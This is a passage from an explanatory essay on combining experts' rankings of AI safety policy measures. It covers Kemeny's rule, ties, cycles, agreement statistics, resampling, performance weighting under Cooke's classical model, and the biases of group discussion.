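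The penalty p for a tie must be at least ½. Otherwise, moving from "A above B" to a tie and then to "B above A" would carry a smaller total penalty than reversing the order directly. Akbari and Escobedo (2023) note in *Beyond kemeny rank aggregation* that the measure is then no longer a proper distance. At exactly ½, a tie is midway between the two orders.

Because the total is a sum over pairs, the whole calculation fits in a small table. Each row gives the votes for a pair and the cost of each way of listing it:

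| Pair | Votes for the first, ties, votes for the second | First above second | Level | Second above first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A and C | 3, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A and D | 3, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B and C | 4, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| B and D | 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| C and D | 4, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

The list A, B, C, D uses the "first above second" column in every row and has a total penalty of 7. Putting B first and A second changes only the top row and raises the total to 8, while tying A and B gives 7.5. No list can score below 7, because A, B, C, D already takes the smallest entry in every row. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* to find a lower bound on the penalty of any list, which an analyst can use to limit how much worse a proposed list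 could be than the best one.

The table also shows when two measures should share a place. For a pair considered on its own, a tie disagrees least with the experts' rankings if the number of experts who tie the pair exceeds the majority's margin. If two experts prefer A, one prefers B and two rank them equal, the margin is one and there are two ties, so a tie disagrees least. When no expert uses ties, a tie never disagrees less than ranking one measure ahead of the other. Romano and colleagues give the example of 100 judges who split 51 to 49. The Kemeny ranking puts the majority's choice ahead, whereas another published method, which tries to match the proportions, would declare a tie. The final order alone doesn't distinguish a 51 to 49 split from 100 to 0, so the organiser should print the vote counts beside it.

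One argument for Kemeny's rule assumes that there is a true order and that experts make mistakes in judging it. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, trace this idea to Condorcet, who assumed that voters have a fixed chance of ordering each pair correctly. On that assumption, the Kemeny ranking is the order most likely to be true. In the panel, if each expert orders a pair correctly 60% of the time, a vote of three to two makes A, B, C, D only 1.5 times as likely as B, A, C, D. As Berker and colleagues point out, the argument also fails if the experts disagree because they value different things, since then there is no single true order.

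Trying every possible list to find the best one quickly becomes impractical. Four measures can be ordered in 24 ways without ties and 75 ways with them, while 27 measures can be ordered in more than 10²⁸ ways even without ties. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This is unlikely to be a problem for a panel on AI safety. Akbari and Escobedo report that exact methods have handled rankings with ties of up to 210 items, and Romano and colleagues note that once the votes for each pair are counted, the remaining work doesn't depend on the number of experts. For longer lists, one can order the measures by median rank and then group neighbours into ties in the way that keeps disagreement lowest. Fagin and colleagues proved that the resulting list's total disagreement with the experts' rankings never exceeds a fixed multiple of the minimum.

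A regulator who can adopt only four of thirty measures may not need a full ranking. Lu and Boutilier's *The Unavailable Candidate Model* criticizes work on combining rankings for often failing to explain why one is needed. One good reason is that measures can become unavailable. If parliament rejects audits, the regulator can move to the next measure on the list without consulting the experts again. If that isn't a concern, she can look directly for the best set of four and ignore the order of the rest.

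### What a tie can mean

These calculations treat a tie as a judgment that two measures are equally good, but the expert may instead be unable to tell which is better or have no opinion of either.

Kemeny's penalty of ½ suits an expert who has studied two measures and thinks they would prevent about the same number of accidents. Romano and colleagues quote earlier authors who call such a tie a "positive statement of agreement". A list that puts one measure well above the other contradicts this expert's judgment, but only half as much as it would contradict an expert who ranked the two in the opposite order.

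An expert may leave two measures tied because she can't compare them, not because she thinks they are equal. She would accept either order, so one of the distances in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) adds no penalty when the final list puts one above the other. This works only if the final list can't contain ties. If it could, and those ties also added no penalty, a list that tied every measure would always have the smallest distance, and it would be useless as a ranking.

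Being unable to choose between two measures also differs from judging them equal. If audits equal reporting and reporting equals drills, then audits must equal drills. But an expert may be unable to choose between audits and reporting, or between reporting and drills, and still be sure that audits are better than drills. A ranking with ties can't show this, so she must either tie all three and leave out that preference, or rank one measure above another when she can't choose between them.

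Experts with no opinion can change the combined ranking by ticking "level". Suppose two more people join the panel and, knowing nothing about the subject, place all four measures level. The order by mean rank stays the same, because the measures' averages all move towards the middle together. The Kemeny ranking changes, because the ties between A and B now outnumber the one-vote margin, and A has to share first place with B. The two people meant to abstain, but their answers counted as votes that A and B are equally good. A "no opinion" box would have avoided this.

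Forbidding ties does not solve the problem, because it forces experts to invent orders they don't believe in. Suppose twenty experts all think B and C are equally good, but the form requires a strict order. If B is listed first and they all follow the order on the page, B beats C by twenty votes to zero and looks like the unanimous choice. If they each toss a coin instead, the votes split evenly only about 18% of the time, so about four times in five the organiser sees a majority that doesn't reflect any real preference. Shuffling the page order for each expert replaces the first kind of error with the second, which is better but can still mislead the organiser.

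In the first round of the study by Ojanen and colleagues, participants had to rank options by importance or relevance. Some found these questions hard to answer and said they considered many of the options equal. The researchers replaced the rankings with five-point ratings in the second round. Allowing ties might have addressed the complaint while still having participants compare the options. Ratings bring back the crowding at the top of the scale that makes agreement surveys hard to use.

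### When experts leave measures out

Many experts will rank only the measures they care about, so the organiser has to decide how to interpret the blanks. Romano and colleagues describe three ways to do this and warn that analysts should state which one they used.

For example, suppose that Experts 1 and 3 had listed only A, as their first choice, while the other three ranked everything as before.

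If the organiser treats a blank as missing, she counts an expert's ranking of a pair only when the expert ranked both measures. Experts 1 and 3 ranked only one measure each, so their rankings don't count. Experts 4 and 5 now outvote Expert 2, and the Kemeny ranking is B, C, D, A.

If she assumes that the experts prefer the measures they named to those they didn't, and that they rank all unnamed measures equally, A comes first again. But the assumed ties among B, C and D now count as expert opinions, and three combined lists share the best fit to the rankings. Each places C level with B, with D, or with both.

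She can also count Experts 1 and 3 as preferring A to the rest, but count no preference from them among B, C and D. The result is then A, B, C, D, the same as with the full rankings.

So A can come top or bottom depending on how the blanks are treated. Treating them as missing is right for an expert who never considered the other measures. It is wrong for a top-ten question like the one in Uuk and colleagues' survey, where everyone saw the whole list and leaving a measure out was itself a judgement. For that kind of question, the last treatment seems best, because it uses everything the expert said and assumes nothing more. Romano and colleagues trace it to a remark in a 2002 paper and say that, as far as they know, nobody had developed it within Kemeny's approach before.

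### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority gave a clear order for the panel of five, but it can also produce a cycle, even when each expert's ranking is consistent. Suppose nine other experts rank three measures. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, A, B; and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by seven to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four, so the majority results don't give a consistent order.

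Such a result is called a majority cycle, and no list can agree with every majority in it. Kemeny's rule overrides the majority whose reversal adds the smallest penalty. The list A, B, C goes against the five experts who put C above A and has a total penalty of 10, while the next best list without ties, C, A, B, has a penalty of 12. If the three majorities are equally strong, as when one expert ranks A, B, C; another B, C, A; and a third C, A, B, those three lists tie for best and the organiser has no principled way to choose.

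Cycles can't arise if an odd number of experts rank the measures without ties, differ only on a single scale, such as from light to strict regulation, and each prefer the measures nearest their own position. But experts on AI safety disagree about several things at once, such as which harms matter most and whether companies will comply, so an organiser can't rule out cycles in advance.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this trouble is not due to any particular rule. With three or more measures, no rule can meet all four of these reasonable conditions: it turns every possible set of rankings into one consistent list; it puts A above B if all the experts do; it orders A and B based only on how the experts order those two measures; and it doesn't let any single expert always get her way.

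Pairwise majority orders A and B using only how the experts rank those two, but it can fail to produce a list. Mean rank always produces a list, but in the earlier example the order of A and B depended on where the experts placed C and D. Kemeny's rule is less sensitive to other measures, though they can still change its order. With the nine experts, it ranks A above C. If B is removed, C moves above A because the experts prefer C to A by five to four.

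No method of combining rankings avoids the theorem, but an organiser can choose the failure that would do the least harm. If she could easily have split or merged some of the measures on the list, Kemeny's rule is the safer choice, because a measure's presence affects the order of the others only when majorities conflict. Akbari and Escobedo also say that rules of this type are more resistant to outliers and manipulation. If the measures are well spread out and no expert has a motive to rank a rival measure unfairly low, the mean rank is a good choice because it is easier to explain and uses more of the information in the experts' rankings.

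### How firm is each place?

Readers of a combined list usually want to know how far the experts agreed. Kendall's W, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, puts this on a scale from 0, when there is no overall trend, to 1, when all the rankings are identical. For m experts and n measures:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

Each measure's rank sum is the total of its mid-ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these rank sums and their average. T, which corrects for ties, is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t measures that an expert ranked equally. In the panel, the rank sums are 11, 8.5, 13 and 17.5, with an average of 12.5, so S is 43.5. Experts 2 and 4 each tied one pair, so T is 12. W is therefore 522 / 1,440, or about 0.36.

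A W of 0.36 is not much agreement. Five people ranking at random would average about 0.2, and they would reach 0.36 or more roughly one time in seven. W also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. It is 0.98 among Experts 1, 2 and 3 and 0.97 between Experts 4 and 5, so the panel consists of two groups that each agree almost completely among themselves and disagree with each other mainly over A. A regulator should treat such a panel very differently from five people with vague and scattered opinions, even if W is the same for both.

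It is more useful to check which places in the list would stay the same with a slightly different panel. The quickest way is to leave out one expert at a time. If either Expert 4 or Expert 5 is left out, the mean rank puts A first. If any one of the others is left out, B stays first. B's first place therefore depends on the panel including both members of a minority, Experts 4 and 5.

Resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap, carries this further. The organiser draws five rankings at random from the five she has, putting each one back after she draws it, so that some experts appear twice and others not at all. She combines the new panel with the same rule, notes the list, and repeats the exercise a few thousand times. With only five experts there are 3,125 possible draws, few enough to work out the exact proportions:

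| Outcome | By mean rank | By Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 34% | 68% |
| B first | 66% | 32% |
| B above C | over 99% | 94% |
| D last | 91% | 68% |

Whichever rule she uses, the winner changes in about a third of the resampled panels. B almost always stays ahead of C, and under Kemeny's rule the two tie in 6% of draws but never swap places. To publish this list honestly, she would need to say that the experts clearly preferred B to C and that first place is in dispute between A and B. D's last place looks secure by mean rank but much less so under Kemeny's rule, because A drops to last when the other camp has a majority on the panel.

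Resampling assumes that the experts are roughly a random draw from a larger population, but organisers usually choose them by reputation or acquaintance. If everyone they invited comes from the same few institutions, the resampled panels will too, and the ranks will look more certain than they are.

### Choosing the rule by its consistency

If no rule is best for every panel, the organiser might use the rankings to choose one. Berker and colleagues propose a method for this called Aggregation by Consistency. The organiser starts with a set of acceptable rules, splits the experts at random into two groups, and uses each rule to produce one list from each group. The organiser then scores the disagreement between each rule's two lists, adding 1 for each pair of measures whose order is reversed and ½ for each pair tied in either list. After repeating this over many random splits, the organiser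 applies the rule with the lowest average disagreement to the whole panel.

The penalty for ties stops a rule from scoring best by ranking all measures as tied. Acceptable rules must also treat all experts alike and all measures alike, since otherwise a rule that always lists the measures alphabetically would be acceptable simply for being consistent.

There are 32 ways to assign the panel's five experts to two groups. Averaged over all of them, the two groups' lists disagree by 1.59 out of a possible 6 when ordered by mean rank, and by 2.16 when ordered by median rank. The method therefore chooses the mean rank, and so chooses B. The median lists disagree more because A's median jumps between 1 and 4 depending on which camp has the majority in a group, while A's mean changes gradually.

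Berker and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial rankings with a known true order. They simulated 100 voters who each ranked 10 of 100 items, using two standard models of how people make mistakes. Under each model, the rule that should in theory best recover the true order also gave the most consistent results between the two groups. This is the main evidence that consistency can stand in for accuracy, and it applies where errors are independent and a true order exists.

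Results on real data varied more. For 119 proposals to use a telescope, ranking by average reviewer score produced less disagreement between groups (0.364 of the possible maximum) than ranking by each proposal's highest score (0.409) or lowest score (0.444). In a larger set of 1,635 telescope proposals, Kemeny's rule did notably worse than the Borda count, but some of the gap may be because the researchers had to stop the search for the Kemeny ranking after 15 minutes per split. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave identical lists for both groups, but it wasn't the same rule each time.

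An organiser of expert panels can commit to the method in advance, so nobody can later accuse her of picking a rule to suit a favoured measure. But extra support for a measure can change which rule the method selects. A measure can therefore fall in the final list after some experts move it up, even if every candidate rule would have rewarded it. Berker and colleagues found this to be rare in their tests, and they proved that it can't be avoided without giving up another reasonable property, that reversing every ranking should reverse the chosen scoring rule.

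They also treat the rankings as fixed, although experts who know how the organiser will choose the rule may rank differently. Panels on AI safety are small, and splitting five experts, or the 14 at a workshop like that of Gekker and colleagues, leaves groups in which one person can change the result, so the estimate of consistency is unstable. With fifty or more rankings, the method is a sensible way to choose between rules that the organiser already finds acceptable. With only a handful, the organiser would do better to publish the lists from both mean rank and Kemeny's rule and say where they differ.

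## Should every expert's ranking count equally?

Every rule described so far gives each expert one vote. If the organiser gave Experts 4 and 5 two votes each, A's three-to-two lead over B would become a three-to-four loss, and A would rank last instead of first under Kemeny's rule. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

### The case for equal weights

To give better experts more weight, an organiser has to identify them. An organiser could check weather forecasters' past predictions, but nobody has a track record of predicting which AI safety measures prevent harm, because there are no outcome data. Job titles and citation counts are easy to look up, but they measure reputation rather than accuracy.

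A short test would often fail to identify the better expert. Suppose one expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. On a ten-question test, the weaker expert would score at least as high as the stronger one about 22% of the time.

Simple averages are also hard to beat in fields where experts have track records. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation forecaster surveys, uses the equal-weight average as its benchmark for that reason. Even those records had gaps, because no forecaster in the sample took part in every quarter.

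With equal weights, the organiser can't adjust the weighting after she sees the rankings. Equal weights also protect dissenters, which some weighting formulas do not. The method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) reduces the weight of forecasters who are far from the consensus. This may reduce errors in sales forecasts, but on the panel of five it would give Experts 4 and 5 less weight just because they are in the minority. An expert who knew about the formula would also have a reason to move towards the majority.

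Finally, companies and campaign groups are more likely to accept a list if every panel member's ranking counted equally. A regulator who counts one expert's ranking half as much as another's has to be able to explain why.

### What equal weights ignore

If experts differ in accuracy, equal weights waste some of what the best ones know. If one expert on a panel is right 80% of the time, two are right 60% of the time, and all three judge independently, their majority is right about 74% of the time. The regulator would do better to ask the first expert alone. According to *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026), the accuracy of a larger group under equal weights depends almost entirely on its members' average competence, so a well-informed minority adds little.

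Equal weights also treat every vote as separate evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The table compares independent voters with experts who each have a 30% chance of repeating the conclusion of a single influential paper and otherwise judge independently. The paper and the experts are each right 60% of the time.

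| Experts on the panel | Majority right, all independent | Majority right, 30% chance of repeating the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |
| 51 | 93% | 65% |
| 501 | over 99.9% | 60% |

In the last column, each expert is still right 60% of the time, but the larger panels are no better than the small one. When the paper is wrong, only about 42% of the experts vote correctly, so a large panel is almost always wrong too.

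In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (2026), Karge, Ferguson and colleagues study the same problem when the shared source is an AI adviser. In their example, 50 people choose among three options and are, on average, at least 30 percentage points more likely to pick the right option than either wrong one. Without the adviser, their formula guarantees that the group picks the right option at least 79% of the time. If each person has a 10% chance of copying an adviser that is right only 20% of the time, the guarantee falls to 16%. These are worst-case limits, so the true chance of success could be much higher. The guarantee falls even if the adviser is always right, which Karge and colleagues attribute to the way they derived the formula.

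Equally good experts can deserve unequal weights if their votes aren't independent. Suppose five experts are each right 60% of the time, but three of them work for the same organisation and always vote alike. Those three are a majority, so the panel is also right 60% of the time. If the organiser counts them as one vote, she has three independent votes and the panel is right 65% of the time. In practice colleagues rarely agree on everything, so she would have to guess how much to discount their votes.

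### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Experts on volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease have gone through the procedure, which Cooke (2016) describes in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

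The organiser first writes roughly ten test questions from the experts' field, with numerical answers that she knows or will soon know and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, over many questions the true answers should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

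The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. With N questions, the organiser calculates

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the actual ones. T is zero if the two match exactly. The score is the probability, read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

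The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise look reliable by giving ranges too wide to be of use. For each question, the organiser takes a background range that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range covered by the four intervals, the score for the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

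and the expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

Two invented experts each answered ten questions. On a typical question, with a background range from 0 to 100, the cautious one gave 20, 40 and 60 and the bold one gave 35, 40 and 45.

| | Expected | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Truth between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
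| Truth between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Truth above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Product | | 0.46 | 0.003 |

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. The bold expert's ranges were four times narrower than the cautious expert's, but the truth fell outside them six times in ten, so the cautious expert gets over 99% of the weight. Calibration affects the weight more because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores vary much less.

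The model also has a cut-off, and experts whose calibration score falls below it get no weight. The organiser sets the cut-off at the level that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. She then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions she wants answered.

An organiser could use the same weights when counting votes between safety measures. But Cooke designed them for combining numerical estimates, and the tests of the model don't show whether the weights improve rankings.

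### Do performance weights work?

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies that used the classical model and found that only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 5%. To test whether the differences were luck, they shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which removes any consistent differences between experts. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the studies, whereas luck alone would be expected to produce that result in two or three.

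Errors that experts share may matter more than the differences between them. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the truth fell in each expert's stated distribution. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in that position, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question the truth lay, on average, near the bottom of the experts' distributions, and on another near the top. Changing the weights can't correct much when the whole panel errs in the same direction. But the 2% figure understates how much experts differ, because an expert who misses widely in both directions has about the same average as one who is well calibrated.

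The fairest way to test performance weights is on questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set weights using 80% of each study's test questions and predicted the answers to the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of the later set of 49 studies.

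Performance weights scored better overall because they gave narrower ranges, but they were less well calibrated. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, so a regulator who is mainly worried about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. The advantage of performance weights was also larger when at least one expert was very good. They scored 2.1 times as well as equal weights in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as well in the others.

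The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the main objections to performance weights in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He asked how the weights perform on new questions and whether they give experts a reason to answer each question honestly. To test performance on new questions, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. He compared equal weights to an index fund that stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

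Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but argued that Clemen's method is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads half the time. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their average is correctly 50%. If the organiser removes one tail from the record, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the new weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, if the organiser removes one head, the average gives that head only a 32% chance. Cooke instead set the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of 26 comparisons.

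Other researchers have reported mixed results. Colson and Cooke describe two analyses by Lin and Cheng. One covered 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, while the other covered 40 and did not. Colson and Cooke add that different teams' software has produced different scores from the same data. Cooke also co-wrote the two largest recent comparisons, so tests by other researchers are useful. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) proposes a rival method and compares it with equal weights and the classical model on 45 studies. It estimates a 99.9% probability that the new method beats equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it beats the classical model. This is indirect evidence that the classical model performs better than equal weights.

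Clemen's question about honesty matters more for rankings. An expert who suspects that her ranges have been too wide can improve her calibration score by deliberately missing a question. Cooke replied that scoring each answer separately would reward the wrong people. He gave the example of two forecasters who assign the same mix of rain probabilities, from 5% to 95%, to 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 45% of the days when she says 45%. For the second, it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. Separate scoring gives the second forecaster the better score, though Cooke calls him wildly inaccurate. But the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, and a regulator who wants measures put in the right order needs that skill. For a ranking, it would make more sense to test how well experts put things in order.

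The test questions also need to be unrelated to one another. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) shows that if one surprise affects several answers, every expert misses several questions at once and looks worse than she is. In simulations, the standard score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to fail 5%. For three real studies, on political violence, conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Test questions about AI would be especially prone to this problem because so many of the answers depend on how fast the technology improves.

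### Test questions for AI safety measures

No standard set of test questions exists for AI safety measures, but an organiser could create some. She could try a new filter on a model, keep the results private, and ask experts how much it reduced successful attacks. She could ask how many incident reports a regulator will receive in the first year of a new law, and score the answers when the year ends. She could also have experts rank safety rules from aviation or the chemical industry whose effects on accidents researchers have measured, and compare the rankings with the measured order.

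To find test questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining the experiment that would answer the real question, then looking for a similar one that somebody has already done but not published. Researchers have found test questions this way for terrorism, political violence and the effect of grants on enrolling children in health insurance, so the method can work for soft subjects. It takes time, though, and in a 2018 study of ice sheets, agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than writing them.

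A harder problem is that skill on the test may not carry over to the real question. The ice-sheet experts answered test questions about their own subject, but an engineer who accurately predicts the results of filter tests may know nothing about whistleblower laws. One solution is to weight experts separately for each type of measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested a similar method on a panel of language models, and subject-specific weights helped most when a model was reliable in some subjects and poor in others. However, with five types of measure and ten test questions for each, every expert would have to answer 50 questions before ranking anything.

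Choosing the test questions is also a way of choosing the experts' weights. If an organiser writes twenty questions about filters and two about law, engineers will probably get most of the weight, and the result will look objective because it came from a test.

### Recruitment already sets weights

Even when every ranking counts equally, each group's influence depends on whom the organiser invites and who chooses to answer. Of the 76 experts who finished the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 40.8% worked in academia, 39.5% in non-profit organisations and 7.9% in industry. People in industry had made up 17.2% of those invited, so their share more than halved because of who answered. Uuk and colleagues suggest that academics and non-profit staff may be more concerned about AI risks than people in industry, and that the survey may have missed practical knowledge about carrying out the measures.

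Small differences of this kind can decide whether a measure makes the list. Suppose 30 of the 70 experts from outside industry and one of the six from industry put a measure in their top ten. That is 40.8% of the panel, enough to pass the survey's 40% threshold. If the organiser restored industry's share to 17.2%, weighted support would be about 38%, and the measure would miss the threshold.

Restoring the shares would make each of the six people from industry count as about 2.2 votes, so one of them changing her mind would move the result by nearly three percentage points. The 17.2% figure isn't a correct target either, because it came from a list the researchers built from influential papers, recommendations and their own professional networks, and people not on that list had a weight of zero.

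### Weights chosen by funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's long-term future, openly gives its experts unequal weights. In its "S-process", a group of recommenders studies and discusses the grant applications. Each recommender then states how valuable it would be to give each applicant more money, and this value usually falls as the grant grows. The funders decide how much to rely on each recommender, and a program uses these weights to simulate how the money would be divided.

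Suppose a funder has $1 million and gives one recommender a weight of 60% and another 40%. If the first thinks a small auditing group deserves $200,000 and the second thinks it deserves nothing, the group can still get the money from the first recommender's share. Averaging their rankings might have put the group in the middle of the list, below the cut-off. The process therefore favours projects that at least one recommender strongly supports over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

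The funders weight recommenders by how much they personally trust them, without testing them. Private donors are entitled to do this with their own money, and they can change the weights in the next round if they are disappointed. But they may trust the people who already agree with them, and they have few outcome data to correct the mistake. A regulator who chose weights this way would have to defend them to the companies she regulates.

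She can avoid choosing exact weights by reporting how unequal they would need to be to change the result. In the panel of five, A stays ahead of B unless Experts 4 and 5 each count for more than one and a half votes. Someone who thinks those two know much more than the others, or that the other three all rely on the same sources, has a reason to prefer B.

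## What changes when experts discuss the ranking as a group?

So far, the regulator's experts have ranked the measures without meeting. If the organiser brings them together, they can correct one another, defer to one another, and rewrite the list of measures before anyone ranks it. Some of these effects improve the ranking and some make it worse, but either kind can bring the experts into closer agreement.

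### Four ways to run the discussion

The simplest form of group discussion is an open meeting. A chair introduces the thirty measures, people speak when they like, and the meeting ends when somebody proposes an order that nobody strongly opposes. This format needs little preparation, but the result depends heavily on who talks most.

In a facilitated workshop, someone with no stake in the result runs the discussion. The facilitator divides the time among the measures, asks quiet people what they think, and often splits the participants into small groups that report back.

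In a negotiated consensus statement, participants agree on a text. A committee circulates a draft, participants object, and the committee rewrites it until few serious objections remain. If half the participants want audits first and half want incident reporting first, the committee can call both priorities without ranking them.

The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed in the late 1960s, limits how much people can influence one another. It has four steps:

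1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence.
2. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and the leader records it, until no new ideas remain.
3. The group discusses each idea briefly, mainly to make sure that everyone understands it.
4. Each person votes in private, for example by choosing five ideas and ranking them.

In the nominal group technique, the leader adds up the votes, and the group may discuss any surprises and vote again. In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq asked groups of seven to describe the job of a student dormitory counsellor. Groups using the technique produced about 33 ideas on average, and ordinary discussion groups about 18. This is a good reason to use the technique to list possible measures, but the number of ideas doesn't show whether the final vote picks the best ones.

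### What experts can learn from one another

Discussion can bring out knowledge that a questionnaire would miss. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this in 2018 by asking a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average answer from four groups, twenty people in all, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

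Discussion can also correct people who have misunderstood the question. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and students must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the vowel and the odd number. Only 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

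People recognise the answer to that puzzle once somebody explains it. Nobody can show in the same way that audits beat incident reporting, so discussion will probably help less with the ranking itself. It should still help clarify the wording. If one expert takes "audit" to mean a review of paperwork and another takes it to mean two months of testing, ten minutes of talk will reveal the difference.

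Experts may also discover that the value of one measure depends on another. The expert who expected audits to prevent 40 accidents, incident reporting 35 and filters 12 would rank filters third. But a colleague might convince her that audits and reporting mostly catch the same problems, so that together they would prevent only 50, while filters stop different ones. Audits and filters would then prevent 52, so a regulator who can adopt only two measures should choose that pair. In 2024 a specialist whom Uuk and colleagues consulted wrote that audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if models that fail cannot be deployed. On that view audits need risk thresholds to work, and a ranking that lists the two separately does not show this.

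### How discussion goes wrong

People who speak early can have too much influence even when everyone behaves sensibly. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt showed this in 1997 with two urns, one holding two light balls and a dark one, and the other holding two dark balls and a light one. The experimenters picked an urn, let each of six students see one ball in private, and had them guess the urn aloud in turn. If the first two students both guess the mostly dark urn, a third who has seen a light ball does best to guess the same, because the two earlier guesses are stronger evidence than one ball. In 56 rounds the early guesses were lopsided enough to outweigh a later student's own ball, and in 41 of those the later students followed them. The first two balls both point to the wrong urn one time in nine. When that happens, the rest of the group may repeat the mistake, and their guesses add no information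 to the first two.

Similarly, if the first two speakers at an AI safety workshop praise audits, a third who has doubts may assume that they know something she doesn't and praise audits too. The chair then counts three supporters, although only two gave their own view.

Status affects whose correct answer a group accepts. In the early 1950s Paul Torrance gave puzzles to American bomber crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had the right answer, more than 90% of crews adopted it. When the gunner had it, only about 63% did. Rank in a crew has nothing to do with skill at puzzles. In a discussion of safety measures, a group may likewise accept a correct answer more readily from a famous professor or the head of a funding body.

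People also go along with a majority they believe is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, each participant matched the length of a line after several others in the room, all secretly working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people judging alone made almost no mistakes. When participants wrote their answers instead of saying them aloud, the figure fell to about 12.5%. Having one ally who disagreed with the majority cut the majority's influence to roughly a quarter of what it had been. These results are a strong argument for voting in private and for inviting at least two people who hold any unpopular view.

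Discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans, which psychologists call polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied more than 500 six-person mock juries that decided how much a company should pay in punitive damages. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured before the discussion. Similarly, a panel whose members all mildly prefer audits could come to prefer them strongly without anyone offering new evidence.

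Finally, groups spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were considered. Groups chose that candidate 83% of the time when every student had all the facts, but 18% of the time when each student saw only some of the candidate's strengths, although the group together had all the facts.

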